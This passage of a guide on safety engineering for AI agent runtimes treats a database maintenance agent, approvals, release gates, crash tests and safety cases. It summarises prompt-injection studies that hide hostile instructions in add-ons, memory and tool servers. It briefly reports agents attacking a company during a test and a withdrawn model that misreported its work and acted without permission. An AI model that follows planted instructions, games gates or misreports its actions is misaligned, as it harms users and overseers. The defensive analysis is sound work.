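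The requirement has to include its exceptions, such as the team's earlier decision to let a deletion go ahead if the list has only become shorter. If nobody writes this exception down, a later developer may extend it to other changes. The requirement also has to cover errors. If the server cannot complete the comparison, it must refuse the write.

The rules for repeated writes and outdated approvals affect each other. Suppose a write succeeds but the reply is lost, so the runtime sends the command again. The first write has already changed the records, so they no longer match the approval. If the server compares the records first, it will report an outdated approval, and the engineer will wrongly conclude that nothing happened. The server has to look up the command's identifier before it compares the records. A team that tests each requirement alone could easily miss this.

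The company also could not drop the identifiers and rely on the record comparison. In the original accident, the engineer gave the repeated command a new approval after the first run had changed the data, so the comparison would not have detected a problem.

### A calendar agent, from hazard to specification

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published account of this process for an agent. Its example is an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list calendar events, update an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she already has a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and she agrees. It then emails her colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment, even though there is no attacker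 and every tool works.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the first steps of STPA. They list the people affected, what each of them values, and the loss that would result if the agent failed to respect it. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely news, so the losses include a leak of private information and a late notice. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses matter enough to address. This leads to two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential event details, with no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify the other attendees whenever it updates an event.

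A model can try to follow these requirements, but a program cannot check "private" or "promptly" without a definition, so each requirement becomes a formal specification. Under the privacy specification, all details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, information derived from private information is at least as private, and every email must exclude data that is private from its recipient. The user can confirm privacy labels. Under the promptness specification, one email to each attendee must directly follow every update.

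The first specification uses information flow control. Software labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from it, and blocks the data from places where that label is not allowed. It would label the title of the medical appointment as private to the user. Text that the model wrote using that title would inherit the label, and the runtime would block it from being emailed to Bob, even if the model had replaced the name of the disease with "a health matter". The second specification is a temporal constraint, a rule about the order of actions.

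The rules fall into four tiers. The examples from the maintenance agent show how the same tiers could apply to it:

| Tier | What the runtime does | Calendar agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data in an email | One customer's records in another customer's ticket |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | An email to each attendee after an update | A log entry for every production write |
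| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notice to each attendee after an update | A new code branch |
| Confirmation | Asks a person | Private information the user may want to share | A production write |

Enforcing these rules requires information that tools do not reliably provide. MCP's tool labels are optional hints, and under the protocol's guidance, applications should not trust them. Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels that cover at least what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The runtime could then keep private data from reaching any tool that writes to an outside system, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For tools from an open market, it would need trusted vendors or some form of certification.

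To check the idea, they modelled the system's execution steps, tools and labelled messages in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches for cases that break a stated rule. Without the safety rules, it quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and the required confirmations in place, it found no such sequence, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

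The search covered every case up to a fixed size, but in a model of the system rather than in working software. It also assumed the labels were correct. If a calendar tool marked the medical appointment as public, the runtime would leak the appointment without breaking any rule. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the policy engine that would intercept real tool calls, so they could not measure how the rules affect a working agent.

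The two specifications can also conflict. The model reads the whole calendar before it writes an email. On a strict interpretation, everything it writes afterwards derives from private data, so the first specification blocks the email that the second requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or allowing emails that follow an approved template. A template seems more reliable if the runtime fills in the new time and place itself, because the model then contributes no text to the email.

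The proposal is for task-specific agents. Doshi and colleagues consider general-purpose agents hard to secure because nobody can state precise requirements for such a wide range of tasks. The maintenance agent is partly task-specific and partly general-purpose. The company can write precise rules for changes to a retention period, but it can hardly do so for a tool that runs any command in a container. For that tool, it has to depend more on the container's own limits.

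### What a check before each action can enforce

The mustlist is the hardest tier to enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines mathematically which rules a gate can enforce if it decides on each action before it happens. Such a gate can enforce only rules that an agent breaks at a definite step. For example, it can enforce "Never transfer more than the daily limit to one recipient" by refusing the transfer that would exceed the limit. It can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation could always still come later, and the payment has already gone through by the time anyone worries that the confirmation is missing.

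The calendar rule is a little easier because the emails must follow directly. A gate can refuse every other tool call until the agent has sent them. But if the model ends its run first, the gate has no call to refuse, and nobody hears about the new time. It would be better for the update tool to send the emails itself.

The same problem affects the function in the FMEA, "run each approved change to the database exactly once". The tool server can refuse repeats, which ensures that a change runs at most once but not that it runs at all. The runtime therefore also has to keep trying, and alert the engineer if it gets no answer. The team should write two requirements, with a test for each.

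Hong, She and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Of those, 88 needed only simple measures, mostly checks on a tool call before it runs. Refusing duplicate writes and outdated approvals belongs in this group. The other five needed information flow control or rules about the order of actions. Those methods are central to the calendar proposal, which shares three authors with this study. A company should probably start with the simple checks.

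The 74% comes from agents with a limited set of tools, and a language model generated the rules for the medical assistant, so other agents could give a different figure. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, procedures and common sense. Rewording can make some of them enforceable. For example, "do not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks" could become "block the compensation tool until the user replies with the word 'compensation'". The new rule is easy to test, but it would block compensation for a customer who asks for her money back without using that word. A team that rewords a requirement should record what the new version no longer covers.

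### From threats to runtime design

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, start from threats and build a runtime around them. They match eight threats with the parts of a runtime that should deal with them. The match gives a team a place to put each control, but the team still has to write the requirement:

| Threat | Agentao's answer | Possible requirement for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
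| Agent has more power than its task needs | Permission boundaries, least privilege | The database account can change only the tables that tickets may concern |
| Agent uses a legitimate power for the wrong person | Authorisation that depends on context | Queries return only records of the customer named on the ticket |
| Memory exposes sensitive information | Limits on what memory covers, redaction | The runtime saves no note that contains a password |
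| Action is irreversible | Confirmation, cancellation, refusal when in doubt | An approval lapses if the command or the records change |
| Nobody can tell who caused a failure | Structured, replayable logs | Each write has a log entry with the name of the approver |

In Agentao, the model only proposes actions. A policy outside the model allows each one, denies it or refers it to a person, and the runtime records the decision before anything runs. This is the right basic structure for binding requirements, but the published procedures have three weaknesses.

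The first concerns outdated approvals. The runtime collects the approved calls from one model reply and then runs them. The published steps include no check that the data has not changed. The maintenance agent's late deletion could therefore happen in Agentao too, unless the tool itself compared the records.

The default is also risky. If no rule matches a tool call and the tool is not marked as needing confirmation, the runtime allows the call. Jin and colleagues write that the runtime refuses unknown tools, but it would allow a known tool whose mark is missing. The maintenance agent's approval rule failed similarly when it did not treat "run query" as a tool that writes.

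The third weakness is in a customer support example, where the runtime sends a reply automatically if its confidence score is at least 0.9. The model supplies this score as an argument in the tool call, so it can get around the requirement by giving a higher number. A binding requirement has to depend on facts that the runtime determines without relying on the model, such as the number of matching records.

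Jin and colleagues provide public code and three example applications, which show that developers can build such a runtime. They claim no formal guarantee of safety and report no quantitative evaluation, including of how much harm the runtime prevents.

### Thresholds set at design time

Some limits have no obvious yes-or-no condition. How many requests may an agent send to a person before it should stop and hand over the task? Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, a study from the University of Birmingham, propose that engineers choose such thresholds before deployment and trace them to the system's goals. Their gate calculates a regret index from 0 to 1:

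regret = min(1, P × S ÷ T)

P grows with the number of prompts the agent has sent. S reflects how slowly people respond and how often they refuse or abandon a request. T measures trust, starting at 1 and falling as regret builds up. At the first threshold, usually 0.6, the agent must switch to more cautious behaviour. At the second, 0.8 in some tests, a person takes over.

In one example, a resident in elderly care takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a reminder instead of the expected five. The index is about 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and about 0.56 after five. The second value is below the usual threshold but above the 0.4 that Almohammadi and colleagues suggest for life-critical uses. Whether the agent becomes more cautious after five unanswered prompts therefore depends on the threshold, which is better set in advance than left to the model.

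The evaluation used 100 simulations of 100 steps each. With the full gate, none ended in "trust bankruptcy", compared with 96% when the system relied on a sensor alone. The gate first intervened after about four steps on average, against 72 for the sensor. The simulations also showed that a first threshold of 0.8 was unsafe. But the events were synthetic, and trust bankruptcy is a quantity within the same model, so the results mainly confirm that the gate's equations work as designed.

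The results on actual language models were weak. Almohammadi and colleagues applied the gate to AgentHarm, a benchmark of 208 harmful tasks, using records of seven models' behavior. The share of blocked tasks rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other five models blocked fewer than 7% of the tasks to begin with, and the gate changed that share by at most 0.6 percentage points, lowering it in one case. The gate therefore offers little protection when a model does not already refuse most harmful requests.

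Even the two good results have limitations. The gate used severity weights for each category of harm, and a deployed runtime would have to identify the category itself. For several other models, the researchers detected refusals by keyword search, which can count an inability to act as compliance. For the maintenance agent, fixed thresholds make sense for quantities the runtime can count, such as approval requests per hour. A regret index based on how people respond to prompts would have missed the 2,000 extra accounts in a deletion.

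### The cost in autonomy and usefulness

Every refusal can also block a useful action. Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy in exchange for stronger guarantees, and recommend asking the user only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. Hong, She and colleagues found that agents given their rules only in the prompt broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checks in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents still completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that the agent learns from a refusal what went wrong and can try a safe alternative. A better model also helps, but not enough. In the airline benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%.

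Rules that depend on judgement are harder to enforce. No simple check can decide whether an email contains personal information, so the runtime needs a classifier, which will miss some violations and block some harmless messages. Ray shows that adding more rules around a classifier cannot improve on the best trade-off between these errors possible with the classifier's information. A runtime can satisfy a statistical guarantee on missed violations by blocking everything, so a company that sets a maximum rate for missed violations should also set one for wrongly blocked actions.

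Measuring that second rate requires a running agent, because the agent may do something different once a gate refuses an action, and old records do not show what. Ray proves that records made without a gate may not be enough to determine the real trade-off. This is another reason to doubt the AgentHarm figures from Birmingham, which came from applying a gate to recorded runs.

Ray's basic model treats a refused action as having no outside effect. That can be wrong for the maintenance agent, as the blocked correction to a retention period shows. The company therefore lets the on-call engineer make urgent corrections without going through the agent, or pause the clean-up job while she reviews the request.

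Refusals also create work for her. If the record comparison sends back one request in three because of harmless changes, she will soon approve the returned requests without reading them. The company can reduce these refusals by running deletions when the database is quiet. It also replaces "run query" with three narrow tools, for changing retention periods, deactivating test accounts and correcting contact details. Any other ticket that needs a production write goes to an engineer, so the agent will finish fewer tickets than planned in the first design.

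## What must be shown before the runtime may be deployed?

The company's requirements now have tests and owners, but a failed test protects customers only if it stops the release, even when a deadline is close. The company therefore needs a gate that blocks the release when a test fails, a named person who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a record of exceptions, and a rule for repeating the analysis when something changes.

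### The release gate

A release gate is a point in the release process that a new version cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. For the maintenance agent, the build system runs the tests for every binding requirement and signs the version only if they all pass. The production servers run only signed versions, so a developer can't get around a failed test by copying the files over by hand.

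The company also needs rules for interpreting test results. Agents behave differently from run to run, so a team could repeat a failed test until it passes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents an experimental runtime, and the rules behind its published results would suit a release gate well. Each result is tied to one exact version of the code, and a correction to the code invalidates the affected tests. An unknown outcome never counts as a pass. If the model does badly, the result stands. Only a confirmed infrastructure fault can justify a repeat, and then the whole group of tests must run again and the failed attempt stays on file.

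Some AI developers set safety conditions for deploying or running their models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a system of "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI then stopped research workloads in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August, many workloads for its Astra models were still on hold until they had environments that met the new standards. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research, which suggests that the conditions did hold work back.

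According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it moves to outside customers. These reviews cover the model and OpenAI's own systems, so the software company still has to check for itself whether its tool server rejects a repeated write.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk remains even if every test passes, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. The company gives this decision to its head of operations because the lead developer would be judging her own work and the product manager has already promised customers a date. The head of operations can sign or refuse to sign a short statement of what can still go wrong, how often the team expects it, how anyone would notice, and how the company would repair the damage.

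OpenAI divides this responsibility differently. Under its 2025 framework, an internal advisory group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation to management, which decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. For training runs, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that several senior managers review the safety argument and that each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the argument and any incident in their performance reviews. Several vetoes make it easier to stop a run, but each reviewer may assume that another has read the details. A small company is probably better off with one named person responsible.

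The company must record exceptions too. Suppose two days before launch, the tool for correcting contact details fails the test in which two copies of a write arrive at once. It is best to release the agent without that tool. If the company wants to keep it, the head of operations can grant an exception, recording the requirement, the reason, a temporary control and an expiry date. On that date, the requirement blocks deployment again unless the tool passes the test. The company allows no exceptions to requirements that prevent permanent loss, such as the record comparison before a deletion.

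Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. Setting these conditions in advance is better than inventing them under pressure, but OpenAI both benefits from the exception and judges whether its conditions are met.

### Changes that reopen the analysis

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats maintenance as a separate stage in an agent's life because models, interfaces and tools change after release. A failure in operation may come from a change nobody tested.

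A newer model can also be less safe than the one it replaces. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. If it had been released, a company that switched to it automatically would have had a less reliable agent behind the same controls.

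For the maintenance agent, the team decides in advance what each kind of change reopens:

| Change | Example | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retires the current version | All tests that use the model, and every FMEA row with a model error as its cause |
| Tool | An update renames a tool or adds an option | The FMEA rows and unsafe control actions for that tool, and the test of the approval rule |
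| Permission | The agent may now write to the invoice table | The list of hazards, the estimate of remaining risk and the signature |
| Prompt | A new instruction tells the agent to finish tickets faster | Tests with hostile tickets, and tests of the stopping rule |
| Conditions of use | The agent also runs at night | Everything that relies on the on-call engineer |

The team should automate the check for this change. When the runtime starts, it can compute a fingerprint of the model version, standing instructions, tool definitions and permissions, and refuse all production writes if the fingerprint differs from the one in the release record. Agent libOS does this for outside tools by fixing their definitions before use and comparing the server's fingerprint again immediately before each call. A fingerprint will not reveal that a supplier has altered a hosted model without changing its name,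 so the company should choose a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one and run a few tests every day.

### Fault injection

Fault injection is deliberately causing a fault in a test system to see whether the safeguards work. The fault might be a crash, a lost reply or a wrong output from the model. To inject a wrong output, the team replaces the model with a script that proposes a harmful command every time, because waiting for a real model to make the mistake could take thousands of runs.

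To test the repeated write, the team sets up a copy of the database with invented customers. The script proposes a command that subtracts 30 days from each of 900 retention periods, because a repeat is easy to see in the data. A test account approves the command. The test program then stops the tool server at a chosen moment and restarts it, and the runtime sends the command again.

| Moment of the crash | Database after the restart | Required result when the command arrives again |
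|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction starts | Unchanged | The server makes the change |
| During the transaction | Unchanged, because the database undoes unfinished work | The server makes the change |
| After the database saves the change, before the reply | Changed | The server changes no rows and returns the first result |
| After the reply, before the runtime logs it | Changed | The server changes no rows, and the runtime completes the log |

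In all four cases, every retention period must end up exactly 30 days shorter. The crash during the transaction can also expose a fault that the earlier analysis did not consider. If the server marks the single-use approval as used before the transaction begins, the crash leaves the approval used but the retention periods unchanged, and the server will refuse the retried command. The server has to record the use of the approval in the same transaction as the changes.

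The team then repeats the test with the identifier check switched off. The third case should now produce periods 60 days shorter. If it doesn't, the test never exercised the check, so the earlier pass is not evidence that the check works.

Agent libOS passed all six cases in a similar series of crash tests, which required that the outside service had received at most one call after a restart. A separate process recorded the calls that reached the service, so the result did not depend on the runtime's own log. Unlike the maintenance agent, Agent libOS does not resend a call when it can't determine whether the service acted. It flags the task for a person unless the service offers a way to look up what happened. The maintenance agent can safely resend because the company's own tool server recognises repeats. For outside services that don't, such as some email or payment systems, the company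 should use Agent libOS's approach.

### How much a clean result proves

The main Agent libOS test suite has 33 tasks, in which scripts attempt both permitted and forbidden actions on files, memory, tools and other resources. Zhang also ran the suite with individual guards removed, and with a simple wrapper that asks for confirmation before tool calls:

| Version | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects |
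|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Approval check removed | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Separation of memory areas removed | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Limit on the rights of copied processes removed | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Confirmation wrapper alone | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |

The full runtime also completed all 33 tasks and never blocked a permitted action. The most useful row for a release team is the one without the approval check, where one task failed but no unauthorised effect occurred. Either the other guards blocked what the check would have blocked, or the suite has no case in which approval is the only barrier. A team with this result should write such a case before relying on the check.

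Zhang's figure of 0 of 119 describes only the actions in the suite, which the developer selected and a script carried out, and Zhang does not present it as a failure rate for open use. Even if the 119 actions had been a random sample of real ones, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 2.5%, because the upper bound after *n* independent trials with no failures is about 3/*n*. At a rate of 2.5%, an agent that takes 200 actions per run would average five unauthorised ones.

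Zhang also tested the runtime with only one real model. It completed all 12 runs safely, including one kind of task in which the agent had to ignore a planted instruction and issue a single refund. Twelve safe runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22%.

### Testing the runtime together with its model

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of complete agents. It ran all 20 combinations of four runtimes (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and five models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3) on the same 328 cases. Each case was a normal office task with one hostile instruction placed in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on, the agent's memory or a tool server. A program hidden from the agent then searched the records for predefined signs of unsafe action and separately checked whether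 the agent had completed the task.

Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe. In 4,344 of the unsafe runs, or 66.2% of all runs, the agent also completed its task, so a release test that checked only for completion would have passed them. Inspecting the finished work would have missed the unsafe behaviour in 810 of these 4,344 runs, because the evidence lay entirely outside the delivered result. The maintenance agent's tests therefore need to examine the database, network traffic and memory file as well as the code it proposes.

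The results also depended on which runtime was paired with which model. Zhou and colleagues found that the combinations were unsafe in 58.0% to 93.7% of runs, excluding inconclusive runs and those in which the agent may never have encountered the hostile instruction. OpenClaw had the lowest unsafe rate with three of the models and Hermes with the other two, so a company can't assume that the safest runtime for one model is the safest for another.

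The attack's success also depended on where the instruction was hidden. When attackers hid it in an add-on, agents acted unsafely in 98.7% of the runs that counted. The same technique succeeded in 46.5% through a tool server. The software company should therefore test each hostile instruction in a ticket, a package's documentation, the memory file and a database error message, even if the first attempt fails.

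The 68% figure doesn't apply to ordinary tickets, because every case contained an attack. "Unsafe" also included forbidden attempts that did no harm. A program answered the runtimes' permission prompts, so the test didn't measure what an attentive engineer would have stopped. Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. Their attacker also could not adapt to the agent's replies.

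### Residual risk and shared causes

A fault tree helps the team estimate the risk that remains when several safeguards could stop an error from causing a loss. Suppose a ticket asks the agent to deactivate test accounts, and the team wants to prevent it from deactivating a paying customer's account. The tree links the events that could lead to that outcome through AND gates, which require every event to occur, and OR gates, which require only one.

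- The agent deactivates a paying customer's account (OR)
  - A wrong list passes both guards (AND)
    - The model puts a paying customer on the list
    - The tool server's check accepts the list
    - The engineer approves the list
  - The change reaches the database by a route that has no guards

Suppose each of two guards misses 1 wrong list in 100. If the misses are independent, 1 wrong list in 10,000 gets past both guards.

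But both guards rely on the same field in the database, which marks an account as a test account. If an import sets this field wrongly for some paying customers, the server accepts them, and the engineer sees "test account" beside each name. Suppose such shared causes explain a tenth of each guard's misses. They then defeat both guards in 1 wrong list in 1,000. The remaining misses, 9 in 1,000 for each guard, coincide only by chance:

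P(both miss) = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is about 1 in 900, or eleven times the risk in the independent case. If the model produces 100 wrong lists a year, the company should expect to deactivate a paying customer's account about once every nine years instead of once a century. Better training for the engineer would hardly help, because the shared cause would still let 1 list in 1,000 through even if the team eliminated every other miss. It would be better to have the server look for recent payments in the billing system, which does not use the faulty field.

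The miss rates also need evidence. By the rule above, the tool server's check would have to catch about 300 wrong lists in a row to support a claim of 1 miss in 100. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 for the pair would take about 30,000 lists. A program can check that many, but an engineer can't, so her miss rate will remain partly a guess. Giving both guards the same wrong lists is more informative than testing each separately, because it can reveal shared causes of misses.

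The problem gets worse if both guards are language models, a risk Reid and colleagues described as monoculture collapse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or architecture, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. The test of 20 combinations gives similar evidence for agents. One kind of hidden instruction in add-ons, aimed at unauthorised access, produced unsafe runs 100% of the time across all the runtimes and models.

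The two studies give the company reason to assume, until its own tests show otherwise, that two guards built on the same model will miss many of the same commands, and to prefer a fixed rule as one of the two guards. Neither study measured how often such guards miss the same command.

### Putting a number on residual risk

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, proposed a more general calculation in July. For each path by which a failure can spread, they calculate

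R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) ÷ K

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, E is how easily it can exploit the system, S is the severity of the outcome, and A is how far the damage spreads. K is the probability of a catastrophe within a stated period without the controls, divided by the probability with them. For the two guards above, K would be 10,000 if they failed independently and about 900 with the shared cause of failure.

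K is the most useful part because the analyst has to derive it from a model of how the system moves between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. In the warehouse robot example, K is 1.53 and the controls lower the probability of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%. In the example of an agent that processes loan documents, K is 1.34 and the probability falls from about 30% to 22%. The framework also penalizes time the system spends in a degraded state that nobody can observe.

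The final scores are 2,563,283 for the robot and 966,412 for the loan agent. These figures are far less precise than they look. They have no unit, and Karim and colleagues offer them only for comparison. Experts assigned the inputs, and the formula treats the terms in the numerator as independent. Both examples cover three quarters of a second, which may suit an imminent robot collision but is an odd period for a loan application. Over that period, the penalty for unobserved states has almost no effect.

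Karim and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping controls need to be modelled jointly and that measured values should replace the experts' estimates. Until then, a team could use K to compare two designs under the same assumptions. The head of operations should not treat a score below some threshold as grounds for accepting a release.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

By now the team has tables, constraints, test results and an estimate of the remaining risk. A safety case connects them in an argument about one system in one setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. The top claim for the maintenance agent is that it is acceptably safe for routine tickets under the company's conditions of use. Each claim below it needs evidence and a statement of what would make it false:

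| Claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| An approved change takes effect at most once | Crash tests, with and without the identifier check | A write that bypasses the tool server |
| A change affects only the records the engineer reviewed | Tests that import accounts between approval and deletion | A job that changes records without updating their version numbers |
| Hostile text cannot cause an unapproved write | Tests with planted instructions in each place the agent reads | A new source of text |
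| The remaining risk to paying customers is acceptable | Fault tree, trials with wrong lists, signed statement | More shared causes than the team assumed |

The team can use the last column to see when to reopen the case. The column also makes gaps easier to see. For instance, crash tests cannot support the claim about hostile text, however many are run.

Most work on safety cases for AI concerns the models themselves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper excludes companies that build products on these systems, so the software company can't expect its model supplier's case to cover the runtime.

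OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It considers the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases into its process. thezvi wasn't sure the September plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would be a great improvement.

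Two of the guidelines would suit a runtime. One is to store the agent's records where nobody can alter them. The other is to pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. The maintenance agent could likewise stop all production writes when the on-call engineer doesn't respond.

### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its guidelines on safety cases are voluntary, and a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes. The law, however, imposes some duties on developers of frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), covers models under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The practices that go beyond legal requirements remain in the Preparedness Framework.

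Proposals for stricter rules were still under discussion at the start of December 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have. They also suggested basing the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

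Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of analysis described here. Providers of high-risk AI systems must run a documented risk-management process throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with data from actual use. They must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those they can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. The remaining risk from each hazard, and overall, must be acceptable. Before release, providers must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The article doesn't prescribe FMEA, STPA or a safety case.

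The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An agent that maintains ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk, although data protection law still applies to the customer records it can reach. A company that built an agent to screen job applicants would have to comply with Article 9 from December 2027.

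## How does analysis before deployment differ from review after an incident?

Suppose the software company had skipped the analysis and released the first design of the maintenance agent. Three weeks later, a customer complains that a month of archived files has disappeared. An engineer traces the loss back through the clean-up job and the shortened retention period to the log, which contains the same command twice, with a timeout in between. By evening she knows exactly how this loss happened.

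An FMEA team finds the same failure by starting with the function and working forward to the effect on the customers' files. The team also lists other possible problems, including an unapproved deletion, a false note in memory and a malicious package. Some of these may never happen, and the engineer investigating the missing files has no reason to look for any of them.

| | Analysis before deployment | Post-incident review |
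|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A function or command that could go wrong | One loss or near miss that has happened |
| Direction of reasoning | From possible failures to their effects | From a known outcome to its causes |
| Evidence | Designs, code, tests, other systems' failures | Logs and people's accounts of one event |
| Typical error | Misses failures, or lists some that never occur | Judges with hindsight, or repairs too little |
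| Power to change the design | Changes are cheap but hard to justify | Changes are costly but easy to justify |

STPA fits this table a little less neatly, since it starts from losses, but they are losses the team has imagined.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to judge it as more foreseeable than it was. The repeated command now looks like an obvious warning to the engineer, though on the day it was two lines among thousands. The bias also affects the repair. If the company decides that the on-call engineer should have noticed the second request, it will send her on a training course, and the tool server will still accept repeated requests.

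### Twenty-two silent failures in one runtime

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, published an unusually complete set of reviews. Wu, an independent researcher, operates a personal-assistant runtime connected to OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send messages to its owner. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the runtime failed while every automated indicator stayed green. They fall into five categories:

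| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A script relies on a command that the production computer lacks |
| A design assumption is wrong | 4 | A program looks for a file in three places, all wrong, and runs without its filter for five days |
| An error disappears or loses its cause | 5 | A digest fails for two days with a bare "502", and the real cause, a used-up quota, never reaches the owner |
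| The model turns an error into a plausible story | 4 | Error messages get into the material for a report, and the model writes about a platform crisis that never happened |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | Developers test and register a new job, but nobody puts it on the schedule |

The silence lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, the operating system was blocking a backup to an external disk. It was also blocking the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the cause.

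A person reading the runtime's output found about 70% of the failures. Unit tests found almost none, although there were 4,286 of them by the end of the study. Wu points out that this is partly due to selection, because a failure that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The owner may also be unusually attentive. Still, the finding led Wu to set aside 30 minutes a week for reading the output as a user would, with no coding allowed.

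Silent failures also occur in other systems. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 in 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks. Those traces come from two security datasets rather than daily use, so the two studies' rates of silent failure aren't comparable.

Wu's reviews separate three layers of cause: the trigger that starts a failure, the amplifier that spreads it, and the concealer that keeps people from noticing. In the invented platform crisis, the trigger was one malformed character on a web page, and the amplifier was a logging function that wrote error messages to the same channel as the data. Removing the character would have fixed only that page, while sending error messages to a separate channel stopped the whole chain of failures and required changing a few characters of code.

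Every recurrence in the record followed a repair that had fixed only the immediate trigger. In one case, Wu corrected a missing line in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Repairs also caused new failures, as when a new helper for retrying failed operations silently stopped twenty scripts partway through. Wu therefore began to turn lessons into general rules, and some of those rules into scanners that check the whole code base. No failure covered by a scanner had recurred by the end of the study, though the newer scanners had been in use for only a short time.

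Wu also compared 15 of the incidents with the runtime's automated rule checks, which numbered 827 by the end. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of the 15 and given partial warning of two. After new checks were added, 13 of the incidents had at least half of the protection needed against a recurrence. In 12 cases, the old checks had missed the incident because nobody had thought of that kind of failure.

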